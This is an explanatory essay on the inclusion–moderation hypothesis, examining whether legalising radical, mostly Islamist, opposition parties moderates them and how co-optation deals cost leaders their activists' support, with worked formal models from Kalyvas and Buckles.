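# The inclusion–moderation hypothesis and the credibility costs of co-opted oppositions

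## What inclusion, moderation and co-optation mean

The inclusion–moderation hypothesis in political science is the idea that radical political groups may become more moderate when a state lets them take part in ordinary competitive politics. It owes much to studies of European socialist and Catholic parties. Most of the current debate concerns Islamist parties in the Middle East, and according to Brookings' *Why we need to rethink political Islam*, much of the recent academic work on mainstream Islamists centers on the hypothesis.

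A ruler who faces a radical opposition party with a real following can ban it and jail its leaders, or license it and let it run for seats. The inclusion–moderation hypothesis predicts that a party with seats to win and lose will drop its revolutionary demands, learn to bargain, and perhaps come to believe in bargaining. The rival prediction is that the party's leaders will look co-opted, so their activists will stop trusting them and some will leave for groups that refuse any dealings with the ruler. In *Democratization, Inclusion and the Moderation of Islamist Parties*, the political scientist Jillian Schwedler (2007) judged inclusion far more likely to produce a moderate political sphere overall, though unlikely to remove every form of radicalism. Both predictions could therefore come true, with the party moderating while its angriest members go elsewhere.

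An Islamist party is one that draws its programme for state and society from Islam. The best-known Islamist organisation is the Muslim Brotherhood, founded in Egypt by Hassan al-Banna, which has branches in many other countries. Al-Banna favoured elections and stood in them, losing twice in the 1930s and 1940s. Schwedler (2011) notes in *Can Islamists Become Moderates?* that the branches reject violence against their own governments, though most of them support Hamas, the Palestinian armed movement. Sayyid Qutb, whose thinking inspired al-Qaeda, also came from the Brotherhood. Jordan's branch set up a political wing, the Islamic Action Front, after the state legalised parties in 1992, according to E-IR's *The Ideological Moderation of Islamist Movements*. Such parties seldom win elections decisively. Charles Kurzman and Ijlal Naqvi tallied 89 parliamentary elections over forty years and found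 that the median Islamic party took 15.5 percent of the vote. Hamid (2011), who cites the tally, suspects that many of these parties are in no hurry to govern and often lose on purpose.

### Inclusion and co-optation

Inclusion here means letting an opposition group take part legally in elections, parliament or government. Exclusion means banning the group from legal politics or repressing it. Many of the regimes that face this choice are electoral autocracies, which hold multiparty elections but keep those elections from threatening their power. Josua (2016), in *If You Can't Include Them, Exclude Them*, notes that most work on the Arab world uses "inclusion" for this kind of formal participation, but she defines it more broadly. She was studying how Algeria and Jordan handled the protests of 2011, which took place largely outside parliaments and parties, so she counted a strategy as inclusionary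 if it responded to a group's demands or its identity. The narrow sense works better for parties because it is usually clear whether a party is on the ballot. Josua also observes that a measure that includes one group may exclude its opponents, and this applies to parties too.

Co-optation means giving opponents posts, money or access in return for cooperation or restraint. The sociologist Philip Selznick coined the term in *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), a study of the Tennessee Valley Authority, an American federal development agency. According to the dictionary entry *co-optation*, Selznick meant that an organisation manages opposition and preserves its stability by giving unelected outsiders some formal or informal power. It chooses them for their elite status, specialist knowledge, or ability to threaten its essential commitments. A radical party is usually co-opted because of the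 threat it poses.

Scholars of autocracy adopted the term "co-optation" but use it in different ways. Gerschewski (2013), in *The three pillars of stability*, defines it as the capacity to tie strategically relevant actors to the regime elite. He mainly means army officers and businessmen, and he assigns the handling of opposition demands to repression. Cuttner (2015) studies co-optation as a response to dissent, in which an autocrat creates a legislature or political parties to bring the opposition into the regime, so in this usage inclusion is one way to co-opt.

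Inclusion is a legal standing that a group can have without owing anybody anything, while co-optation is an exchange. A licensed party that turns down every cabinet post and attacks the government from the opposition benches is included but not co-opted, while a banned movement whose leaders quietly draw state salaries is co-opted but not included. Josua distinguishes the two partly by what the ruler gets back. She treats co-optation as a kind of legitimation that also benefits the recipient, for example through office or rents (income that depends on political favour). Other legitimation, if it works, earns the ruler acceptance, while co-optation earns loyalty.

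Many offers to opposition parties involve both inclusion and co-optation. Suppose a king legalises an Islamist party, lets it contest a third of the seats and gives it two ministries, on the understanding that its preachers will stop attacking his foreign policy. The party gains a platform, constituents to please and practice in bargaining, the conditions under which the moderation hypothesis predicts change. Its members can also see what their leaders received and what the leaders gave up in return.

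That second fact matters to the party's base, the activists and loyal voters on whom its leaders depend. The credibility cost of a deal is the support and trust leaders lose with this base by dealing with the regime. Disappointed members may leave and form a splinter group, or they may strengthen the hostile faction, the part of the opposition that rejects any settlement with the stronger side. Rivals can add to these losses by outbidding, which means taking a harder line to win over the same supporters.

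Political scientists also use "credibility" to mean a party's ability to convince outsiders that it will behave moderately once in power. Stathis Kalyvas, whose work Schwedler discusses, compared Belgium's Catholic party of the late nineteenth century with Algeria's Islamic Salvation Front of the early 1990s on this point. A credibility cost, by contrast, arises inside the party, among people who may want the opposite assurance, so a gesture that reassures the generals may alarm the activists.

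Sofia Fenner, a political scientist whose *Shouting in a Cage* (2023) deals with co-opted parties in North Africa, writes that almost all scholars of authoritarianism agree that co-optation helps authoritarian rule last. If they are right, a ruler has reason to co-opt opponents whether or not anyone's beliefs change.

### Whose moderation, and of what

Moderation is movement along a scale from radical towards moderate, so a party can moderate somewhat and still hold views that most liberals would reject. Behavioural moderation is a shift to elections, compromise and non-confrontational methods, whatever the group believes. Ideological moderation is a change in beliefs towards accepting pluralism and rival views. In the 2011 review, Schwedler sorted the research by which of these changes each author tries to explain and whether the author looks for it in groups or individuals.

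Most studies examine the behavioural moderation of groups, specifically which rewards and penalties lead an organisation to give up violence or confrontation and follow the rules. Samuel Huntington's "participation/moderation tradeoff" is an early version of this approach. Behavioural moderation is comparatively easy to document, because a group either lays down its arms or does not, but it can still be hard to explain. Omar Ashour, who studied armed Islamist movements, found three different outcomes in Algeria alone. The Islamic Salvation Front abandoned violence, the Armed Islamic Group tried to and failed, and the Salafi Group for Preaching and Combat became more radical. Ashour explains these outcomes through a combination of state repression, inducements, contact with outsiders, and a leadership that followers trust enough to accept its change of course.

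Other authors study the ideological moderation of groups, meaning change in a party's shared positions. Janine Astrid Clark examined a committee of Jordanian opposition parties in which the Islamic Action Front worked alongside leftists and liberals. The Front cooperated in many areas but not on its red lines, the issues on which it would not compromise whatever the incentive. Many of the Islamists believed that sharia, Islamic law, had fully settled these issues. Schwedler's *Faith in moderation* (2006) also studies group moderation, comparing a Jordanian party with a Yemeni one.

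Carrie Rosefsky Wickham studied the ideological moderation of individuals in the Wasat (Centre) Party, which was formed in 1996 by activists who had left the Egyptian Brotherhood. Some of its leaders had shunned leftists in the 1970s and 1980s but were cooperating with them by the 1990s. Wickham argues that positions they first took for advantage became principles. In Schwedler's reading, the compelling evidence concerns two people whose views changed over several decades. The Wasat leaders also seem to fall well short of Wickham's demanding standard, a substantive commitment to the peaceful alternation of power, pluralism and citizenship rights. In 2008 Wickham revised her view, arguing that Islamists need not adopt democratic values to count as moderate.

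Results from one of these lines of research do not automatically apply to the others. Many authors assume that they do, and that behaviour changes first and belief follows. Güneş Murat Tezcür, working on Turkey and Iran, disputes this order, arguing that beliefs can change alongside behaviour and that leaders may need to rethink their ideas before the party can change course at all. The direction of causation also varies between studies. Schwedler's work on Jordan treats cooperation with leftists as a result of changed commitments, while Wickham's work on Egypt treats it as a cause of them.

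### Why "moderate" is an ambiguous word

A party can be moderate in its methods but radical in its aims, or the reverse. For example, one party might contest every election and never use weapons, yet want to replace the constitution with rule by clerics. Another might fight the police in the streets when its only demand is that the government hold the local elections it promised.

A test based on violence also groups real cases awkwardly. Schwedler observes that it puts the Brotherhood's branches in the same class as politically quiet Salafis, who follow a strict reading of Islam, and the conservative clerics of al-Azhar in Egypt, although these groups' aims range from small reforms to a complete overhaul of government, economy and society. It also puts Hamas in the same class as al-Qaeda.

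The meanings of "radical" and "moderate" have also shifted with scholars' sympathies. In the 1960s and 1970s, scholars often paired "radical" with "progressive" to describe leftists trying to overthrow dictators. By the 1980s and 1990s, liberal writers on the Middle East reserved "radical" for groups that used violence, partly to criticise regimes that repressed peaceful opponents along with armed ones. In research on transitions to democracy, "moderate" frequently describes people who will settle for limited reforms that leave the existing elite's power intact. Schwedler says that, in this sense, the radicals may be the real democratisers. Tezcür describes a related "paradox of moderation", in which an opposition sincerely moderates its beliefs and behaviour but strengthens the autocracy because it no longer presses for substantive reform.

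The meaning of "moderation" also varies by issue. A party may accept electoral defeat but refuse to discuss changing inheritance law. Clark and Schwedler, who encountered this problem while studying women's activism in Islamist parties, proposed replacing the single label with distinctions specific to each issue. They would separate accommodationists from nonaccommodationists on participation in state institutions, and legalists from contextualists on the reading of religious texts. One person can be both an accommodationist and a legalist. This approach seems right, although it makes findings harder to combine across countries, since a party that changed its position on coalitions and one that changed its position on women's rights have changed in different ways.

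### Problems of measurement

A party may pretend to be moderate. *Islamists, democracy and Turkey*, an article in the journal *Party Politics*, describes a group of scholars who hold that Islamists use elections as a façade, a view that no voting record can disprove. Schwedler argued more generally in the 2006 book that political behaviour alone is insufficient evidence, because actors can behave as moderates while harbouring radical plans. Public language is also weak evidence. Kurzman and Naqvi found that Islamist election platforms had come to contain more about democracy, minority rights and women's rights, and less about sharia, jihad and hostility to Israel. But Michaelle Browers, who studied alliances between Islamists and secular parties in Egypt and Yemen, argues that liberal rhetoric need not indicate liberal views, and that the slogans which hold such alliances together can hinder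 discussion of gender and religion.

Too much suspicion, however, makes the hypothesis untestable. Schwedler describes a trap in which Islamists are either fanatics, whose actions nobody can predict, or rational actors, who are capable of deceit and so should not be believed. Internal documents and debates help somewhat, because a party has less reason to perform for its own members than for the public. But they can also mislead where credibility costs are high. Leaders who have sincerely changed their minds may tell the base that the new line is only a tactic, because the base would forgive a tactic more easily than a change of mind.

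Selection bias is a separate difficulty. If the groups that enter legal politics had already moderated, included parties will look milder than banned ones even if inclusion changed nobody. Inclusion may then make moderates more visible rather than increase their number. Tezcür suspects something similar, arguing that institutional incentives work on actors who have already abandoned radical world views. A real test would have to begin with groups that once tried to overthrow a regime by force, but few studies deal with them. Schwedler names Ashour's study as among the first. Researchers also introduce bias because they mostly meet a group's more liberal members, who live in Cairo and other big cities, write blogs and give interviews.

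Selection also affects the rival prediction. *Opposition Parties and Elite Co-optation in Electoral Autocracies* uses data on party organisations from 1970 to 2019. Parties were less likely to be co-opted if they could mobilise many people or if their leaders had passed decisions down to lower ranks, especially when the party stood far from the ruler in ideology. Co-opted parties thus tend to differ from other parties before they make a deal. When one of them later loses supporters, the deal may have caused the loss, or the party's support may already have been weak.

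Finally, a party can appear to moderate when only its leading faction has changed. Imagine a party council of 100 members, of whom 60 oppose any coalition with secular parties and 40 favour one. If 25 of the opponents resign, the council favours a coalition by 40 to 35, though no one has changed their mind. Something similar may have happened in the Egyptian Brotherhood. Mona El-Ghobashy traces its turn towards competitive politics partly to the rise of a "middle generation" from the campuses of the 1960s and 1970s, as elders shaped by prison lost influence. To tell a change of mind from a change of personnel, researchers have to follow the same people over time, as Wickham did on a very small scale.

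Researchers also need to track the 25 who resigned. If they leave politics, the opposition as a whole becomes milder. If they form an armed splinter group, the party will still have moderated, but the ruler will face a smaller and more dangerous enemy.

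## How taking part in politics can moderate a party

According to Schwedler, Samuel Huntington saw moderation as a radical group's side of a "democratic bargain" with the government. The government lets the group enter legal politics and compete for office. In return, the group gives up violence and any commitment to revolution, accepts the country's basic social, economic and political institutions, and pursues its policies through elections and parliament. This requires much more than disarmament, because a revolutionary party that accepts the existing institutions has agreed to stop pursuing the change it was founded to bring about.

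How much a party gives up depends on those institutions. Kavasoglu and Koehler point out in *Social Polarization and Electoral Incentives for Islamist De-Moderation* that Tunisia's Islamists moderated after 2011 by accepting electoral competition and constitutional limits, while Morocco's moderated by accepting the king's ultimate authority. Both met Huntington's terms, although only the Tunisians committed to democracy.

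Political scientists have suggested several reasons why a party would keep to the bargain after winning seats. Each depends on conditions that some countries lack.

### The search for votes

A party whose base is too small to win has to find other voters. Anthony Downs explained in *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957) why this tends to pull parties towards the middle. Suppose voters are spread along a scale from 0 (strictly secular) to 10 (strictly religious), and each votes for the nearer of two parties. A secular party at 4 and an Islamist party at 9 would split the vote at 6.5. If the Islamist party moves to 7, the split moves to 5.5 and the party gains the voters between those two points. It loses nobody at the religious end, because it is still the nearer party for those voters.

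Adam Przeworski and John Sprague described a similar course for socialist parties, which entered elections expecting immediate gains and eventually compromised on their original objectives. Kurzman and Naqvi (2010), in *Do Muslims Vote Islamic?*, apply the argument to Islamic parties, which they define as all parties that seek a larger role for Islam in political life. They add that the middle of the electorate in most Muslim societies is politically liberal and culturally conservative. In the World Values Survey, Muslims were as likely as non-Muslims to support democratic ideals but considerably less comfortable with abortion, divorce and jobs for mothers of young children. An Islamist party seeking swing voters should therefore become more supportive of elections while staying conservative about the family.

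The party platforms that Kurzman and Naqvi collected roughly fit this prediction. They found 48, dating from 1969 to 2009, which covered only a third of the Islamic parties that had run for parliament. More than three-quarters endorsed democracy. Half called for sharia, and a third of those did not specify who would decide what it required. The economy was among the top three concerns in 19 platforms, and sharia in 17. Sharia, jihad and hostility to Israel each appeared in a majority of platforms until the mid-1990s, and in half or fewer afterwards.

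For twelve parties, Kurzman and Naqvi had platforms from at least two dates, which makes it possible to check whether the parties themselves changed or the trend arose only because newer, milder parties had joined the sample. Eight of the twelve promised sharia at first, and four of those eight, including Jordan's Islamic Action Front, later dropped the promise. No party added it. Three of the five parties that had referred to jihad stopped doing so. The Egyptian Brotherhood moved in the other direction in 2007, when it circulated a draft platform proposing a council of religious scholars that could overrule some state decisions, something its earlier platforms had ruled out. It never formally adopted the draft, perhaps because of the outcry.

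*After the Arab Spring* (Kurzman and Türkoğlu, 2015) extended the data to the end of 2014 and found that the liberal trend had stalled since 2011. This fits poorly with the vote-seeking argument, because the 2011 uprisings opened up elections in several Arab countries and should have made swing voters more valuable.

Browers objects that liberal wording need not show liberal beliefs, and her objection applies to all of this evidence. She found that very different Arab political groups used shared terms such as democracy and human rights. Platforms are still reasonable evidence of what party leaders thought would attract voters or allies, and Downs's argument depends only on that.

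The election results show why an Islamist party might want new voters. The median vote of 15.5 percent mentioned earlier is for all the Islamic parties in an election combined. Across the 21 countries studied, the median single party won 7.3 percent of the vote and 6 percent of the seats. Islamic parties also did worse where elections were freer. By Kurzman and Naqvi's coding, the parties' median combined share of seats was 10.5 percent where they faced few irregularities and 20.4 percent where they faced systematic ones. Kurzman and Naqvi caution that governments may restrict elections most where Islamists are popular. They also found that the parties' participation had little effect on civil conflict either way. The best predictor of conflict during and after an election was conflict before it.

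Moderation does not always win a party the expected votes. *Rise of Moderate Islamic Parties* (Karakaya 2019) cites a study by Yildirim and Lancaster which found that moderation raises electoral support for Islamist parties. But according to McCarthy (2023), Tunisia's Ennahda moderated its behaviour and ideology, then conciliated its rivals, and lost votes and members. Some parties also do not try to win as many seats as they can, which leaves them little reason to moderate to attract swing voters. In Lebanon in 2000, Hezbollah won 11 of the 27 seats reserved for Shias and might have won several more if Syria had not made it limit its candidates.

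Downs's argument also depends on where the voters are. In the example above, the Islamist party moved from 9 to 7 and gained everyone between 5.5 and 6.5. Those voters might be 20 percent of the electorate if most people sit near the middle, but only 4 percent if the electorate is divided into a religious and a secular camp. Suppose the move also makes some of the party's most religious supporters, 6 percent of the electorate, stay at home in disgust. The party then gains a net 14 points in the first electorate and loses a net 2 in the second.

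Kavasoglu and Koehler tested this reasoning on Turkey's ruling Justice and Development Party (AKP), which grew out of an Islamist movement. They collected more than 35,000 parliamentary speeches given by 874 of its legislators from 2002 to 2018. A language model, GPT-4o, scored each speech by adding a point for every Islamist element and subtracting one for every secularist element. Its scores agreed with those of human coders on 91 percent of a sample of 300. Turkish parties rank their candidates on district lists, so the legislator who won a party's last seat in a district is the first to lose it if the party's vote falls. In districts with an above-average split between religious and secular parties, legislators at greater risk of losing their seats used stronger Islamist rhetoric. Among speeches that contained any such rhetoric, a rise of one standard deviation in vulnerability was associated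 with about 16 percent more of it. The estimate was about 13.5 percent under a second method, which allowed for the possibility that past speeches had affected a legislator's place on the list.

Competition can therefore push politicians away from the centre, at least in what they say. The study found little evidence that it also moderates them, since vulnerability made essentially no difference in the less divided districts, where Downs's theory predicts that legislators at risk of losing their seats will soften their language. The speech scores are also somewhat ambiguous, because they counted criticism of the army and other unelected guardians of secularism as Islamist, although a secular democrat might make the same criticism. The AKP governed Turkey throughout these years, so the study tests how competition affects an established party and cannot show what happens when a radical party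 first enters politics.

### Organisation and the fear of punishment

A party may grow cautious even when caution wins it no votes. Robert Michels, a sociologist who studied Europe's early socialist parties, argued that competing in elections on a large scale forced them to build bureaucracies, and that running these bureaucracies drew the parties away from revolution. A party with offices and paid officials can lose them, and the officials, who would suffer first, have a strong say in what it does. His argument explains why leaders might avoid a confrontation that their members would welcome.

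Taking part in politics should moderate a party less if its real strength lies outside its electoral organisation, in mosques or charities that would survive the party's closure. Cautious leaders also make little difference if they cannot make the activists obey.

Taking part in legal politics also makes a party easier to punish. Tezcür argues that Islamists who organise for elections expose themselves to constant state surveillance and to outside influences that weaken their ideological unity. This makes it harder for them to pursue a radical agenda, because the regime can crack down on them and their own members may become discontented. Sheri Berman similarly stressed the role of sanctions in moderating Europe's radical parties.

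If a party restrains itself out of fear, then the threat of exclusion produces much of the moderation that the hypothesis credits to inclusion. The threat has to be conditional, because on this account a party has no reason for restraint if it expects no punishment or expects a ban whatever it does. Schwedler notes that even committed moderates might turn to violence under severe repression or complete exclusion. Restraint also doesn't show that a party's beliefs have changed, since a frightened party may behave exactly like a converted one for years.

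### The commitment problem

Votes, organisation and fear restrain a party while others hold power, but its situation changes when it is about to win. Kalyvas (2000), in *Commitment Problems in Emerging Democracies*, examines elections in which a religious party expects a majority while its opponents still control the army. The party can take office only if the incumbents allow it, so it has a strong reason to promise restraint. But the incumbents can't rely on that promise, because they know a party of zealots would make it too.

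Suppose the generals value a moderate religious government at +10, a religious dictatorship at −50, and a coup, with the fighting that may follow, at −10. If *p* is the probability they give to a moderate government, they will accept the election only if 10*p* − 50(1 − *p*) is greater than −10, so *p* must exceed two-thirds. Reassuring speeches will not raise *p* by much, because they are easy to make whatever the party intends. Expelling the party's best-known radicals may raise it a good deal, because a party controlled by those radicals would not do it.

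Kalyvas found only two cases that fit this description, Belgium between 1870 and 1884 and Algeria between 1988 and 1992. In both, moderate leaders were willing to compromise but had to deal with a radical wing.

Belgian Catholics mobilised after the Liberal party adopted an anticlerical programme in 1878. Their parliamentary leaders accepted the liberal constitution, but the radicals, who had the support of the lower clergy and controlled almost all of the Catholic press, wanted to overthrow it. In 1879 Pope Leo XIII asked Belgian Catholics to stop attacking the constitution. The church then made the press comply and forced several prominent radicals out of public life, including the bishop of Tournai and the movement's chief ideologue, Henri Perin. The Catholic party won the election of 1884 on a clerical programme. The Liberals let it take office although they had the means to stop it,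 and the Catholics left the liberal institutions in place.

The moderates in Algeria's Islamic Salvation Front tried much the same thing. They took over the party in 1991, after the state had arrested its two main leaders. Led by Abdelkader Hachani, they removed most radicals from the candidate lists and suspended five prominent ones from the party's executive body. In November they held a giant rally in Algiers to display the new moderate image, but the seven-year-old son of Ali Benhadj, a jailed radical preacher, repeated his father's favourite saying against the constitution, and the crowd answered with a call for Islamic revolution. In the first round in December, the Front won 47.2 percent of the vote and 188 seats, 28 short of a majority. Before the second round, another leading figure announced that Algerians would have to change how they ate and dressed. The party disowned such statements,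 but secular Algerians were already terrified, and in January 1992 the army cancelled the election.

Kalyvas attributes the different outcomes largely to religious organisation. The Belgian radicals' own creed was based on obedience to the pope, and defying him could have meant expulsion from the church. An Algerian preacher who defied the Front was still a Muslim and often still had a mosque, since thousands of mosques had escaped state control. Kalyvas qualifies this argument by noting that both parties were young, which made them easier to discipline, and that the Belgian church needed the party leaders' help. A religious hierarchy might also choose not to help. The Belgian bishops were ideologically closer to the radicals and backed the moderates only when they saw that a moderate victory would avert serious losses.

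Schwedler objects that Kalyvas compares Islam as a whole with the Catholic Church alone. Christianity as a whole has no pope, and neither religion requires any particular arrangement of authority. On her reading, his evidence concerns a struggle over religious authority in Algeria in the early 1990s and has little to do with Islam as such. The objection is a good one, and parts of Kalyvas's own account support it. He treats Iran as an exception, and he describes how the rise of the Front interrupted an Algerian programme to bring the clergy under state control. A narrower claim survives the objection, that moderates can reassure their opponents only if somebody has the authority to silence the radicals. Two cases a century apart make this claim plausible but cannot establish it.

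Schwedler also points out that credibility depends partly on the audience, since some incumbents would not believe any signal, however costly. Kalyvas concedes that religious parties often face opponents whom no reasonable compromise would satisfy. He concludes that the safest course is for a young religious party to start with a low vote and learn to control its members while still in opposition. In 2000 he thought Jordan might be the best prospect for this.

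A purge is convincing because it hurts the party that carries it out, and much of that harm comes from the activists' anger. In Belgium the church put its reputation behind the purge, but Hachani and his colleagues had to act alone.

### Learning from rivals

A party could respond to all of these pressures without any of its members changing their minds. Wickham's 2004 study of Egypt's Wasat Party is about people who did change their minds. She calls this political learning, Nancy Bermeo's term for how people modify their beliefs and tactics after severe crises, frustrations or dramatic changes in their surroundings. Wickham argues that even a limited political opening gives Islamists a practical reason to work with rivals, and that the experience can then alter their core values.

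According to MERIP's *We Are a Civil Party with an Islamic Identity* (1996), Wasat's founders wanted a party somewhere between cooperating with the West and waging war on the "un-Islamic" elements of Egyptian society. Wickham compared the founders' current views with their earlier statements, and their new cooperation with leftists on political reform is central to her argument.

Her definition of ideological moderation has two parts. The first is the "abandonment, postponement, or revision" of radical goals so that a movement can take part in normal competitive politics. The second is the substantive commitment to democratic principles described earlier. These set very different standards. A party that shelves its programme for ten years meets the first even if it plans to revive the programme afterwards.

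Wasat comes reasonably close to meeting the first standard but falls well short of the second. Its leaders still wanted a political system based on Islamic law. By Wickham's own account, their conception of Islam was too inflexible to fully reconcile religious and democratic values, and they avoided the word "democracy" in their formal platform.

The case is also an odd one for a theory of inclusion, because the Egyptian state barely included the party. It refused Wasat a licence four times, according to Jadaliyya's *Al-Wasat Party*, and the party gained recognition only through a court order in February 2011, a week after President Hosni Mubarak's fall. The experience of running a legal party therefore can't explain why the founders changed their minds in the 1990s. The study supports Wickham's claim that small openings and contact with rivals can matter, but it provides little evidence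 about the effect of a licence.

Schwedler doubts that learning explains very much. Neither Wickham nor Ashour, who uses the same idea, gives an example of contact with rivals that failed to moderate anyone, although Clark found that such contact did not change Jordanian Islamists' red lines. People might equally learn to be radical from dealing with a regime that has no intention of reforming. And if two activists have the same experiences but only one changes, saying that one of them learned does not explain why the other didn't.

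At a United States Institute of Peace roundtable, Wickham criticised scholars for equating moderation with growing support for democracy, because this overlooks Islamist leaders who embrace some parts of democracy and reject others. Her book on the Brotherhood (Wickham 2013) describes agendas in which new themes of freedom are in tension with older, illiberal ideas of sharia, and it does not attribute the changes to a single chain of cause and effect.

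### Whether behaviour or belief changes first

El-Ghobashy's study of the Egyptian Brotherhood and work by Samer Shehata and Joshua Stacher rest on the usual view that behaviour changes first and belief follows. Belief may follow because leaders who have to defend a compromise to their followers need religious arguments for it, and come to accept those arguments after repeating them enough. In her research on Jordan, Schwedler gives internal debates of this kind a large role.

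Tezcür disputes this order. He argues that leaders draw on their own experiences, new ideas, or challenges from younger activists to rethink their views. At one point he calls ideological change a precondition for behavioural change, which fits poorly with his broader position that the two can happen side by side and in no fixed order. The broader position is easier to defend, since parties can change their tactics out of fear alone.

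Browers goes further and questions whether inclusion starts the process at all. Islamists and leftists can work together only if some people on each side are already willing to, and she traces much of the thinking behind that willingness to periods of exclusion and conflict. On this view, the important change happens before a ruler opens the political system, among individuals, many of them working outside party lines. Asef Bayat's work on Iran also describes a change of belief that did not begin with a political opening. Former revolutionaries there turned against the idea of a religious state after living in one. Both accounts are hard to reconcile with a theory in which ideas merely follow incentives. Muller, in *Making Muslim Democracies*, similarly questions whether church hierarchy or political inclusion can explain Christian Democracy in Europe without considering the development of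 doctrine.

One way to separate these views is to see what a party does when the incentives weaken or reverse. If incentives alone produced its moderation, the moderation should fade too. Eva Wegner and Miquel Pellicer argue that Morocco's Justice and Development Party went on moderating after the state had reversed some of its earlier political openings, which suggests that opportunity was not the only cause. Turkey's AKP, by contrast, called itself conservative and accepted secularism while the army and the courts could still threaten it, then returned to religious appeals after it had broken their power. Kavasoglu and Koehler interpret such shifts as strategy, and their evidence on individual legislators points in that direction. It does not rule out a sincere change of mind among some of the AKP's founders, who may have lost influence as Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's leadership became more personal.

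## Why a deal with the regime can cost leaders their supporters

A leader who becomes willing to bargain with the regime still has to keep the support of the party's activists. In 2010 thousands of members of Togo's main opposition party, the Union of Forces for Change, protested against their own leader, Gilchrist Olympio. President Faure Gnassingbé, whose family had controlled the country for nearly half a century, had recently won an election that the opposition called rigged, and international observers supported the complaint. Olympio then tacitly accepted the result by agreeing to a deal that gave his party several cabinet posts. According to *Opposition Parties and Authoritarian Control* (Buckles 2017), the protesters' signs read "Down with the Traitors" and called Olympio a killer.

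Party members expelled Olympio over the deal. Gnassingbé had gained the cooperation of Olympio and the officials who became ministers, but not of the people who marched. Another Togolese party, the Renewal Action Committee, publicly turned down his approaches. Members of an opposition party in the Democratic Republic of the Congo also expelled their leader in 2014, when he joined a unity government.

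### The price of a leader

According to Buckles, whether opposition leaders accept a deal with the regime depends on how much they rely on activists. Activists work for an opposition party without pay because they oppose the regime. They organise voters and protesters, tell the leadership what people in their district want, and suffer most of the repression. A leader with many activists can survive a confrontation with the ruler, but she is likely to lose them if she joins him.

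Buckles turned this argument into a formal model, also published as a journal article, *Internal Opposition Dynamics and Restraints on Authoritarian Control* (2017). In every period, a ruler can hand out benefits worth 1 in total, and he offers an opposition leader a share *x* of them. She can accept and join the government, or refuse and mobilise her supporters against him. Mobilising forces him to make concessions worth *z*, which is larger when the regime is more vulnerable, but it reduces her own payoff by *c*.

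The strength of the activist base, *φ*, lies between 0 and 1. A leader who mobilises survives into the next period with probability *φ*, because a strong base can withstand repression. A leader who accepts a deal survives with probability 1 − *φ*, because a strong base does more damage when it leaves. If she does not survive, she gets nothing from then on. She gives the next period a weight of *δ* compared with the present one, so a patient leader has a *δ* close to 1.

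If she always mobilises, she gets *z* − *c* now and, with probability *φ*, faces the same prospect again next period. Calling the total value *M*, this means that *M* = (*z* − *c*) + *δφM*, so *M* = (*z* − *c*)/(1 − *δφ*). By the same reasoning, always accepting *x* is worth *x*/(1 − *δ* + *δφ*). She accepts if the second amount is at least as large as the first, which makes her lowest acceptable offer

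x̂ = (*z* − *c*)(1 − *δ* + *δφ*)/(1 − *δφ*).

The table shows this calculation for *z* − *c* = 0.3 and *δ* = 0.9. The last column shows what she would accept if a strong base still helped her to mobilise but never deserted her after a deal.

| Base strength *φ* | Value of always mobilising | Lowest acceptable offer | Lowest acceptable offer if activists never left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.37 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
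| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| 0.8 | 1.07 | 0.88 | 0.11 |

A leader with a stronger base demands a larger payment partly because mobilising becomes more rewarding, but this effect is small. At *φ* = 0.8, she would accept 0.11 if her activists were sure to stay, but she demands 0.88 because they probably won't. The difference, 0.77, is the credibility cost in the model, or the extra payment she needs in each period to make up for the risk of losing them.

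The ruler cannot offer more than 1, so there is a base strength above which the leader refuses everything:

φ̄ = [1 − (*z* − *c*)(1 − *δ*)]/[*δ*(1 + *z* − *c*)].

With the same numbers, φ̄ is about 0.83. If the regime were more vulnerable, so that *z* − *c* was 0.6, φ̄ would fall to about 0.65. Below this limit, the ruler always prefers meeting the leader's demand to facing her protests, because conflict harms them both. Above it, they fight even though a deal would spare them both that harm. At the other extreme, if the leader would lose more by mobilising than she could win, she cooperates without being offered anything.

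Rulers can therefore co-opt weak parties by offering them little, and may do so even when the parties are no threat. President Omar Bongo of Gabon made the leader of a party with 0.8 percent of the seats his vice president in 1997, and the man kept the post until 2009. Buckles also notes the irony that "briefcase parties", which politicians set up mainly to obtain money and posts, are in the worst position to demand much because they attract few activists.

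### Parties with a rival leader

Activists in this version of the model can only leave. In Togo they stayed and removed the leader, which usually requires somebody to replace him. Buckles therefore adds a rival inside the party, who can challenge a leader after she makes a deal. The rival gives up *q* to mount the challenge, which succeeds with probability *φ*. If he wins, he has to mobilise against the ruler in every later period, because he owes his position to the activists.

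A rival with a weak base would probably lose, and if he won, he would inherit a party that could not withstand repression for long. He therefore stays loyal unless *φ* reaches *q*/[*δ*(*q* + *z* − *c*)], assuming he and the current leader face the same cost of mobilising. Below that threshold, the activists have nobody to act for them, and the smallest offer the leader will accept falls to the level in the table's last column. Having a rival makes a party with a weak or middling base easier to co-opt.

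The smallest offer a leader will accept jumps at the threshold. With *q* = 0.3 and the other numbers unchanged, the threshold is about 0.56. A leader whose base is just below it would accept about 0.06, while one whose base is just above it would demand about 0.81. At *φ* = 0.6 she would demand 1.04, which is more than the ruler has. The ruler may refuse even a demand he could meet, because the rival might take over the party anyway and fight him from then on.

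The jump is partly due to timing. A leader who loses her post to a rival never receives the first payment, whereas in the simpler version she collects it before the activists leave. If she could collect it here too, her price at *φ* = 0.6 would be about 0.42. The low prices below the threshold also depend on the doubtful assumption that activists with no champion stay in the party and do nothing. If they could leave whenever they liked, having a rival would not lower the leader's price.

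### Whether activists reject every deal

Buckles assumes that activists resent any outcome that leaves the ruler in power and that no deal can increase their loyalty. He admits that the evidence that activists dislike deals is anecdotal and needs checking.

The results depend heavily on this assumption, because *φ* stands for both the leader's chance of surviving a confrontation and her chance of losing her party after a deal. These can differ, since activists may be very good at withstanding repression and still tolerate some deals. Suppose the first chance is 0.8 but the second is only 0.2, perhaps because the deal frees prisoners or sets a date for a fair election. The leader's lowest acceptable offer is then 0.30, compared with 0.88 in the original model. A ruler might therefore do better to spend his resources on things the activists want than on the leader. The model rules this out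 because it lets him pay only the leader.

South Africa's Freedom Front Plus, a small opposition party, consulted its local organisations extensively over whether accepting a government post would alienate its supporters. This suggests that activists don't always object to such posts, since the party would otherwise have had little reason to ask. South Africa is more democratic than most of the countries Buckles studied, so the party's supporters may have had less reason to regard a post as a betrayal.

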